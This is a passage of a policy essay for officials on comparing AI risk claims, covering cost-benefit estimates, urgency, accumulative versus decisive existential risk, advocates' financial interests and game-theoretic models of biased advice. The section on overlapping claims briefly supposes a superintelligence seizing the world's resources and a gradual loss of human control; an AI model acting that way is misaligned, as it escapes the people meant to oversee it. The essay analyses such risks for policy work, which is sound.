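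They define a global catastrophe as one that would kill at least five people in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Governments give future benefits less weight than present ones, and discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

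The weak point is the figure of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. But if the true figure were 0.05, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would no longer be worth its cost. AI safety and governance would also receive at most $10 billion of the money, so the result is little evidence of whether the AI measures are worthwhile on their own.

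Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% and that spending 1% more on prevention would reduce that risk by at least 0.01% of its size. Since American agencies value a life at about 180 times what an average person consumes in a year, the rough calculation is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of national income. A fuller model gives 15.8% a year if the danger comes in ten years. If it comes in twenty, the figure falls to 10.2%, because more years of spending can make up for spending less each year. Including the welfare of one future generation raises the ten-year figure to 29.5%.

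These are enormous sums, but Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was nothing. This happened when the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main model, unlimited spending could remove half the risk. If it could remove only a tenth, the best amount would be zero, even with the risk of extinction still at 1%. So an advocate who has shown that a risk is large must also show that something can be done about it.

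Philanthropists have a related formula. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 for what became the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt later defined its three factors:

- importance: the good done by solving 1% of a problem
- tractability: the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage by which an extra person or dollar increases the resources

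Multiplying them together gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness is worth including because one more hearing probably achieves less on a subject that has already had twenty. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, argues that tractability varies between problems by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000, far less than their size does. If so, size is a reasonable first guide when nobody knows what works, but Jones's zeros are a good reason not to rely on size alone.

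### Importance and urgency

Advocates tend to use "important" and "urgent" interchangeably. Here, importance is the value of an effort that starts now, which is broader than importance in the philanthropists' formula. Urgency is how much of that value is lost if the effort starts later.

Suppose risk A has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, in whatever unit the official has chosen, and an effort would avert 1% of that loss. The value of the effort is 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. Risk B is already causing a loss of 50 a year and will continue for ten years, for a total of 500. An effort of the same cost would avert 1% of that total, so its value is 500 × 0.01 = 5.

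Now suppose the official waits two years. For A, the delay halves the value of the effort from 2 to 1, perhaps because companies will by then have built systems that are hard to change. For B, two of the ten years of harm can no longer be averted, so the value falls from 5 to 4. B is more important than A, but the two are equally urgent because waiting lowers the value of each by 1.

If the probability of A is ten times higher, at 20%, the ranking changes:

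| | Value if effort starts now | Value if it starts in two years | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A at 2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Risk A at 20% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A is now four times as important as B and ten times as urgent. At any probability between 2% and 5%, A is more urgent than B but less important, so an advocate for A and an advocate for B could each truthfully tell a committee that their risk should come first.

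Urgency also depends on the effect of delay. If the effort against A would work just as well in two years, and the loss could not happen before then, waiting would do no harm, even at 20%. An advocate who wants action this session should therefore be able to say what will become harder by the next one. Waiting may also bring better evidence, an advantage the example leaves out.

### When the claims overlap

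So far A and B have been separate risks, but the harms AI does today may also make a later catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to pursue its own goal. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

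Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and AI-driven surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack does so much damage because the earlier harms have left society unable to cope.

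*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already argued that existing AI could contribute to existential risk without being its direct source. The paper borrows the term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. AI could be a risk factor if rivalry over the technology made such a war more likely or discouraged safety precautions.

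If they are right, work on present harms has a second benefit that the formula should include. Suppose the effort against B also lowers the probability of A from 2% to 1.98%. That prevents a further loss of 2 on average, so the effort is worth 7 instead of 5. The extra 2 equals what the direct effort against A would achieve.

Nobody knows whether this second benefit is real or how large it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track, and replies that recognising the complexity helps people design better monitoring. That may be true, but it doesn't give an official a probability, and Kasirzadeh lists measuring accumulative risk among the unsolved problems. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it, even though people who lose their jobs or privacy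 can organise and change the law. This is a strong objection to any prediction of steady decline, but it offers little reassurance, because Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

The distinction also affects what an official should do. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control and international monitoring, like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. So two advocates who both warn of existential risk may want different laws. Accumulating harm is also easier to overlook because, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, there may be no single event that reveals it.

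Overlap makes it easy to count the same danger twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a catastrophe could speed up a gradual loss of human control, and how dependence on AI could leave people less protected against a catastrophe. Its formula for the total risk amounts to this:

total risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it proves permanent + chance of reaching the same end without a catastrophe

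If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, one in five catastrophes would be permanent, and the chance of a permanent loss of control without a catastrophe is 3%, then the total chance of a permanent outcome is 2% + 3% = 5%. An official who added the two advocates' figures would get 13%.

### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

The formula needs a single unit for the size of the harm. Governments already use the value of a statistical life to put deaths and money in the same unit. Agencies estimate it from what people say they would pay to avoid small risks, or from their behaviour, such as the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

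This figure can be used to check roughly whether a threshold's death toll and dollar amount are consistent. At $11.8 million per death, California's threshold of 50 deaths equals $590 million, reasonably close to its threshold of $1 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues treat a million deaths and $100 billion as equally severe, but at the same value a million deaths equal $11.8 trillion, more than a hundred times as much. However, an American value may not suit deaths around the world.

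A precise dollar figure can also hide disputed choices. If Shulman and Thornley had discounted at 3% a year instead of 7%, the $646 billion would have been about $945 billion. They point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be worse. The method relies on how people treat small risks to themselves, so applying it to extinction stretches it much further. Jones calculates that, at $10 million per life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average yearly US income per person.

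Lost rights are harder to value in money. People accept higher wages for dangerous jobs, but there is no comparable market for selling their vote or their protection from discrimination. Saeri and colleagues had to put such losses on the same severity scale as deaths, and they concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

An official can list deaths, money and rights separately and work out which relative weights would change the decision, instead of fixing those weights in advance. Suppose one bill would save 40 lives on average, and another of the same cost would prevent 2,000 people from being wrongly refused housing by an algorithm. The first bill is better only if one death is worse than 50 wrongful refusals. Legislators may disagree about that, but they can debate it openly without any technical knowledge of AI.

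## What each group of advocates stands to gain

Once a claim is clear enough to compare with others, an official still has to decide how much to believe the person making it. Almost everyone who warns about AI, or says not to worry about it, gains something if officials agree.

### How far to discount a warning

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is real, and an advocate then warns about it. The official should ask how likely the advocate was to give this warning if the risk is real, and how likely if it isn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which the official uses like this:

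new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a risk has a 10% probability of being real, the odds are 1 to 9. If an advocate would warn about it 95% of the time when it is real and 90% of the time when it isn't, a warning multiplies those odds by about 1.06 and raises the probability only to 10.5%. If the advocate would warn only 20% of the time when the risk isn't real, a warning multiplies the odds by 4.75 and raises the probability to about 35%.

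An interest in warning raises the second figure, because it gives the advocate a reason to speak up even when there is no danger. But it can't make the warning evidence against the risk. If an advocate would warn whatever the facts, the ratio is exactly 1 and the official's estimate stays at 10%. An advocate's interest is therefore a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the advocate's word, and only evidence about the risk itself can refute the claim.

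A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence because people seldom make one unless they believe it. If someone who loses by warning would do so 30% of the time when the risk is real and 3% of the time when it isn't, the warning is ten times as likely when the risk is real. An official who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was real would then raise that estimate to about 53%. By the same arithmetic, if a company would call its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, its reassurance would lower a 10% estimate of danger only to 9.5%.

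Nobody can measure these percentages, so the official has to guess them from what is known about each group's interests.

### AI companies

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, puts Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier level, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic had overtaken Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in lobbying spending. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

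Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total combines donors who want different laws. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z were spending to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Amodei, by contrast, has publicly opposed attempts to stop states from regulating.

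A company that wants to avoid rules has a reason to understate risks, but companies also have reasons to overstate them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave two in Undark in 2023. Warning about extinction costs a company much less than fixing bias, surveillance or job loss, and also advertises how powerful the technology is. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote, though he accepted that most of the extinction statement's signers were sincere.

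The first reason has weakened since then. Calo expected action on extinction risk to consist of vague papers and workshops, but Amodei now asks for the government to have the power to block a company's training runs. Asking for an expensive law still requires little sacrifice if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

The direction of a company's slant therefore depends on the risk. OpenAI is being sued over harm to children, so its reassurances on that subject deserve strong skepticism. Its warnings about the dangers of superintelligence deserve the same skepticism. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued on 30 November for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A company can sincerely want one international limit and still oppose fifty state laws, but a state legislator could fairly ask OpenAI why its allies are putting money into local races.

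### Campaign groups, their funders and academics

Campaign groups depend on donations, and people give more readily to prevent a disaster than a nuisance. This pushes the groups towards overstating whichever risk they work on. The Good Ventures gift to Hinton's safety work is one grant that followed a warning.

Anthropic's flotation has complicated advocates' incentives. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put another 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities preparing to seek gifts from newly rich employees, most of whose shares are locked up until next spring. The company's accounts also contain a large charitable expense, which *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) treats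 as a cost to investors. An AI safety group that hopes for some of this money has reason to sound worried about AI in general but go easy on Anthropic. Its future income may also depend on Anthropic's share price.

Some groups attacked Anthropic anyway. The Center for AI Safety led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the shares began trading, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Signing went against the interests of any safety group that might have received Anthropic money, but a group that never expected any lost nothing by signing and gained publicity.

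The organisations that publicise the industry's spending are advocates too. Campaign Legal Center and Issue One campaign against the influence of money in politics, and the news division of POGO, a government watchdog, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). All three organisations look more necessary when the sums look alarming. This interest is easy to deal with because a legislator's staff can look up the lobbying figures in public filings in an afternoon.

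Academics don't file such reports, and their interests are harder to see. Some have roles outside their universities that an official should know about. The list of signatories shows that Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT, also chairs the Future of Life Institute, and that David Krueger, who teaches at the Université de Montréal, founded the group Evitable. Calo suspected that companies would respond to extinction warnings by donating to computer science labs that shared their outlook. The same argument applies to Calo, because a specialist in AI law has more to offer on discrimination and surveillance than on runaway machines. Academics probably exaggerate the importance of their own specialty more than they exaggerate the overall danger of AI.

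### Sceptics and commentators

Sceptics can earn a living from doubt, just as campaigners can from alarm. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) attacks the movement that many AI safety researchers come from, and partway through asks readers to buy subscriptions. Paying readers tend to want more of what they subscribed for, which would push newsletter writers who are worried about AI risk to overstate it and those who scorn such worries to understate it.

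People also face pressure not to voice doubt. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy meetings where people apologise before raising sceptical points and insist they aren't really sceptics. If this is common, officials hear less doubt than the people in the room feel. Salvaggio thinks talk of superintelligence rests on flimsy evidence and helps companies sell their systems, but writes that "the AI risk community is not full of cynics and frauds." This concession doesn't help Salvaggio's argument, so it is more credible than it would be from someone inside that community.

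### Trade bodies and governments

Trade associations speak for many companies. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying between January and March. An association's members may disagree about superintelligence, but they all have to pay for compliance, so their common position will usually understate the need for rules. A company can also resist a bill through its association while its chief executive calls for regulation. An official who hears both can ask the company whether the association speaks for it.

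Governments also have interests. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability and wanted them to keep quiet. An administration that wants less public discussion of AI before an election has a reason to understate the risks. State attorneys general have a reason to overstate them. Most are elected, a lawsuit on behalf of children attracts favourable coverage, and lawyers write complaints to present one side as strongly as they can.

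### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics who agree on little else have described Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The plan includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators and a waiting period, and would give the government power to hold back dangerous models.

Sacks's version rests on fixed costs. Suppose the assessments, audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule because it would lose little and face fewer competitors. Doescher (2026) adds a financial motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue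 keeps growing at its extraordinary rate. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown.

The details of the plan fit this less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the parts on federal and state power. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states are mostly free to exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they complied with the law. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rule that overrides state laws and protects anyone who follows it from lawsuits.

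The waiting period of 60 to 90 days also seems to burden the leader most, because a company that is catching up has fewer models advanced enough to hold back. Sacks's objection about small custom models depends on whether the law would cover them. Amodei writes about frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, but a badly drafted definition could cover many less advanced ones too. Legislators can settle this by reading the bill and, if necessary, changing a threshold, without working out what Amodei really wants.

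The other attack comes from people who think Anthropic is too reckless. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and quietly weakened its safety pledges. Its signatories include the heads of PauseAI's global and American branches, who want to halt the development of advanced AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, highlights two very different signatories: Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, also signed.

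No single interest explains this list, which makes the shared complaint harder to dismiss. But rivals had an obvious reason to sign just before a share sale, and the signatories don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Their complaint is evidence about Anthropic's conduct but has little bearing on the chance of losing control of AI. The same is true of Sacks's charge, because a law designed to enrich Anthropic might still reduce a real risk, and Amodei might be sincere but wrong about the danger.

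### What Anthropic's delay cost

Claims about motives are hard to check, so it helps to look at what advocates give up. A sacrifice is informative when someone who didn't believe the warning would be unwilling to make it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and offered a new example in November. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

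Investors did not treat this as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that rise would be worth roughly $100 billion. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may already have known about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus had disclosed a pretraining delay, possibly the same one, and warned that safety measures could hurt growth. Still, an announcement that coincides with a jump in the share price is weak evidence that a company is willing to lose money.

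In his account of how Anthropic improves the industry, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes reward such practices too. If so, these benefits offset part of the cost of caution, and a company that cared only about profit might also adopt some of these practices.

The delay also seems to do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using a model, the group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so a low estimate helps its argument. But Lifland says the model probably underestimates the postponement slightly, and the estimate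 is easier to trust because this admission weakens the group's case.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This would probably do more than its other promise, though it sounds smaller. The table shows the estimated effects if companies kept waiting like this while AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent confirmation.

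| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the proposed law would add only a few months, on these estimates. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

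The measures could still have required a large sacrifice from Anthropic, even if they have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Skilled people are scarce, so this may well be the largest sacrifice in the package, although the company could move them back.

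Suppose a company that believes its warnings would take such steps 80% of the time, and a company that uses warnings for publicity would take them 50% of the time. The ratio is 1.6, so an official who began at 50% should become about 62% confident that Anthropic means what it says. That is a modest gain, and the official would still need a separate reason to think the company is right.

Amodei could have taken the more expensive step of postponing the share sale, but Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he was not worried enough to do so. A week after the September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum. A company that fears a race may sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone,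 even though this looks hypocritical. A cynical company would behave the same way, so the episode shouldn't change an official's view of Anthropic's sincerity much in either direction.

Individual employees sometimes give clearer evidence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns shortly before it went public, and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated". If someone had compensated Coxon for leaving, the resignation would lose most of its value as evidence, so the suggestion is worth checking, but an official shouldn't accept it without support.

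The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July risked less. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. A real slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they hold, so their request went against their financial interest. But they asked only for the means to slow down, and signing with more than a thousand colleagues is much safer than resigning.

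## Getting information from advocates who overstate

An official who ignores an advocate because the advocate gains from alarm also loses whatever the advocate knows. Economists have modeled how much a listener can learn from a slanted adviser, where slant is how far the adviser wants to move the decision from what the facts support. Most of these models assume that the adviser knows the truth and that the listener knows the adviser's slant. Neither assumption holds for AI risk, so the models' numbers are only illustrations, but their reasoning suggests questions an official can ask a witness.

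### Why a vague answer can be worth more than an exact one

Much of what officials hear is cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk from a biased adviser can still convey information, but only coarse information.

Suppose an official can spend up to $100 million on an AI risk. An adviser knows the right amount, but the official considers every amount equally likely to be right. The adviser wants to spend $10 million more than the right amount, which is a slant of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For both of them, the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error.

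If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would add $10 million to each. The official would learn to subtract $10 million, so the adviser would add $20 million, and so on until the figures were useless. The official would then spend $50 million whatever the adviser said. Both would be worse off than if the adviser had been honest, but the adviser has no way to credibly promise honesty.

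The adviser can credibly say whether the right amount is below or above $30 million. If it is below, the official spends the average of the remaining possibilities, $15 million, and if it is above, $65 million. An adviser who knows that the right amount is exactly $30 million wants $40 million, which is equally far from both. If the right amount is lower, the adviser prefers $15 million to $65 million, and if it is higher, the reverse, so the adviser has no reason to lie. In general:

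cut-off = 1/2 − 2 × slant

As the slant grows, the cut-off falls, reaching zero at a slant of 0.25. At that slant or higher, the adviser would always say "above" and the official would learn nothing. If the slant is below 1/12, the adviser can credibly distinguish three ranges.

Even one cut-off reduces the official's expected squared error by 63% at a slant of 0.1. "Below" is the more informative answer because it narrows the range to $30 million, compared with $70 million for "above". An official can therefore ask an advocate whether a risk deserves more or less than a fairly modest sum, and take particular notice of "less". A precise figure from the same advocate is not more credible because it is precise.

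The official will usually have to guess the adviser's slant, but a wrong guess isn't necessarily disastrous. If the official assumes 0.1 and the true slant is 0.2, the adviser will say "above" whenever the right amount exceeds $20 million, and the official will spend $5 million too much on average. The bigger problem is that many advocates probably have a slant above 0.25, and asking them about one risk on its own is useless.

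### Asking for a ranking

An advocate who exaggerates every risk may still be honest about which is worse. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) considers an adviser who knows about several issues and wants too much done about all of them. Suppose an official can spend up to $100 million on each of two unrelated risks, A and B. An official who knew nothing about either would spend $50 million on each. If the adviser credibly says that A needs more, the best estimates become about $67 million for A and $33 million for B, because the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 100 averages about 67 and the smaller about 33.

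The adviser can't exaggerate both risks in a ranking, because moving one up moves the other down. The only possible lie is to reverse the order. Suppose the right amounts are $80 million for A and $40 million for B, and the adviser wants $30 million more for each, a bias so large that the official couldn't rely on anything the adviser said about one risk alone. Suppose also that the official gives $67 million to the risk ranked first and $33 million to the other. An honest ranking leaves A $43 million short of what the adviser wants and B $37 million short. A reversed ranking leaves A $77 million short and B $3 million short. Since large shortfalls do disproportionate harm, the adviser prefers the honest ranking. The adviser and the official disagree about how much to spend, but both want to spend more on the worse risk.

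Ranking two risks reduces the expected squared error by a third, and ranking five reduces it by two thirds, slightly more than the cut-off did with a much less slanted adviser. With enough independent risks, the ranking reveals almost everything. But it can't show anything that raises or lowers all the risks together. If AI progresses faster than expected, every AI risk may become more serious while the ranking stays the same. An official who wants to know whether AI deserves attention at all could add other dangers, such as pandemics, to the list.

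Advocates also have a reason to leave some risks tied in a ranking. Suppose an official acts only on risks whose estimated seriousness is above 0.6. If an adviser fully ranks three risks, the official estimates them at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and acts on one. If the adviser says only that two of them are worse than the third, the official estimates each of the two at 0.625 and acts on both. A witness who calls several risks "top priorities" may be doing this, so it is worth asking which comes first.

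#### Advocates with a favourite

A ranking works best when the adviser cares about the risks roughly equally. Chakraborty and Harbaugh calculate that an adviser with a slant of 0.5 on two issues can compare them credibly if the adviser cares less than three times as much about one as about the other. With a slant of 1, the limit falls to five thirds. A single-issue group is far outside these limits. A group that works only on loss of control gains from ranking it first whatever the facts, so an official can learn almost nothing about loss of control from its ranking.

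The group can still reveal something about the other risks. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, the example is a news network that wants its audience to take two political scandals seriously, but gains four times as much from concern about the first. On the same scale of 0 to 1, an audience that knows this will respond roughly as follows:

| What the network plays up | Estimate for its favourite scandal | Estimate for the other scandal |
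|---|---|---|
| Its favourite | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| The other | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Playing up the network's favourite scandal barely changes the audience's opinion of it, but playing up the other scandal changes opinion a great deal, because the network gives up something to do so. The more one-sided the network's interest, the closer its choice of which scandal to play up comes to a simple report on whether the other one is serious.

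An official can ask a single-issue group to rank the risks other than its own. A group that works on loss of control has less to gain from lying about whether fraud is worse than job loss. But it may know little about either, and it has some reason to favour risks whose remedies, such as a slower pace of AI development, would also help its own cause. An official could ask several single-issue groups for these rankings and check whether a risk ranks high even among groups that don't work on it.

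### Recommendations that suit the listener

Advocates can distort a comparison even when they have no favourite. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the listener about which of two projects is better but, unlike the listener, sees no benefit in choosing neither.

Suppose a committee has one free hearing date, which it could use for either of two AI bills or for housing. The first AI bill is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Housing is worth 5.2. An AI advocate knows the true values of the two bills, wants the committee to choose the better one, and doesn't care about housing.

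If the advocate always named the better bill, the committee would know that the first bill was worth 7 whenever the advocate recommended it. If the advocate recommended the second, the committee would learn only that the first was worth 1. It would then expect the second to be worth its average of 5 and would choose housing. The advocate therefore has a reason to recommend the first bill even when it is worth 1 and the second is worth 4. In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the advocate does so in a third of such cases. The committee always accepts a recommendation of the first bill but accepts the second only a quarter of the time.

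The distortion favours the first bill, even though the second is better on average, because the first sounds more impressive once somebody has recommended it. Bills against catastrophic risk may well have this advantage over bills with modest but dependable benefits. An advocate who cares about both could push the catastrophic-risk bill for fear that the committee will otherwise drop AI altogether.

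The remedy is for the committee to decide whether AI gets the date before asking the advocate which bill should have it. If the committee commits the date to AI and lets the advocate choose the bill, it can expect a value of 6, compared with 5.75 if it keeps housing as an option. This works only because the advocate and the committee agree about the two bills, so it would be a bad way to deal with a company that wanted the weaker one.

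#### What people did in an experiment

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested several of these predictions on 80 students at Indiana University. Half played consultants who knew which of two projects, A or B, was better. The rest played clients, who could follow the advice or take an outside option that paid the consultant nothing. The table shows how often consultants recommended the worse project and how often clients accepted each recommendation, in the second half of each treatment.

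| Situation | False claims for A | False claims for B | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant earns the same from both | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Consultant earns twice as much from A, and the client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Client unsure; consultant does earn more from A | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Client unsure; consultant earns the same from both | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
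| Equal earnings, but A is worth more to the client when it is the better project | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

The acceptance rates in the two "unsure" rows are the same because clients couldn't tell the two kinds of consultant apart.

Clients who knew that the consultant earned more from A became too suspicious. Given how often consultants actually lied, these clients should have accepted A about 68% of the time. An official who dismisses everything an interested party says would make the same mistake.

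When clients didn't know who had a stake, even consultants who earned the same from either recommendation lied about half the time when A was better. They recommended B because recommending A would have made them look paid to do so. Clients had reason to become more suspicious of B, but they didn't noticeably do so. A researcher suspected of being close to the AI industry might similarly exaggerate a company's failings to appear independent. Asking every witness to disclose financial interests and affiliations therefore protects honest witnesses too, because they no longer need to prove their independence. The last row shows that disclosure is not enough, because consultants with nothing to hide still told clients what they were inclined to believe. Officials would do well to hear the witnesses before revealing which risk they themselves consider most urgent.

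### Evidence that an official can check

Advocates also bring test results, incident logs and internal documents. If a speaker can hide such evidence but can't fake it, silence becomes informative.

Suppose everyone knows that a company has given its model a safety score from 1 to 5. A company with a 5 will publish it. An official who sees no score can then conclude that it is 4 or lower, so a company with a 4 will publish too, to avoid being taken for worse. The same applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only a company with a 1 stays silent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that one interested party can be enough to bring out all the relevant evidence. But the listener has to think strategically and know both the subject and the party's interests well.

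The reasoning breaks down if the company might have nothing to show. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a listener should then make of silence:

estimate after silence = chance that there is no evidence × original estimate + chance that the speaker is hiding evidence × average of what the speaker would hide

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, and that a test could move this estimate to any figure from 0% to 100%, all equally likely. If there was a 50% chance that the company ran the test, its silence should lower the official's estimate to 41%. If there was a 90% chance, silence should lower it to 24%. An official can therefore learn a lot by establishing that a test took place. Officials should ask which tests a company has run before asking about the results, and a public register of tests would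 provide this information without forcing anyone to publish a result.

Forcing companies to publish every test result can backfire by discouraging them from testing. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that the expected belief after a test equals the belief before it, so the effects of good and bad results balance out on average. A company that must reveal every result therefore gains nothing on average from testing but still has to pay for it, so it would do better not to test. A law that requires publication should also require the tests.

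Silence is also hard to interpret when the official doesn't know which way the speaker leans. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, shows that some experts can then steer a listener to their preferred decision using only true evidence. This could easily happen with AI companies. A company might want investors, but not regulators, to see a result showing that its model is very good at breaking into computers. Before reading anything into a missing result, an official should ask who would have wanted it published.

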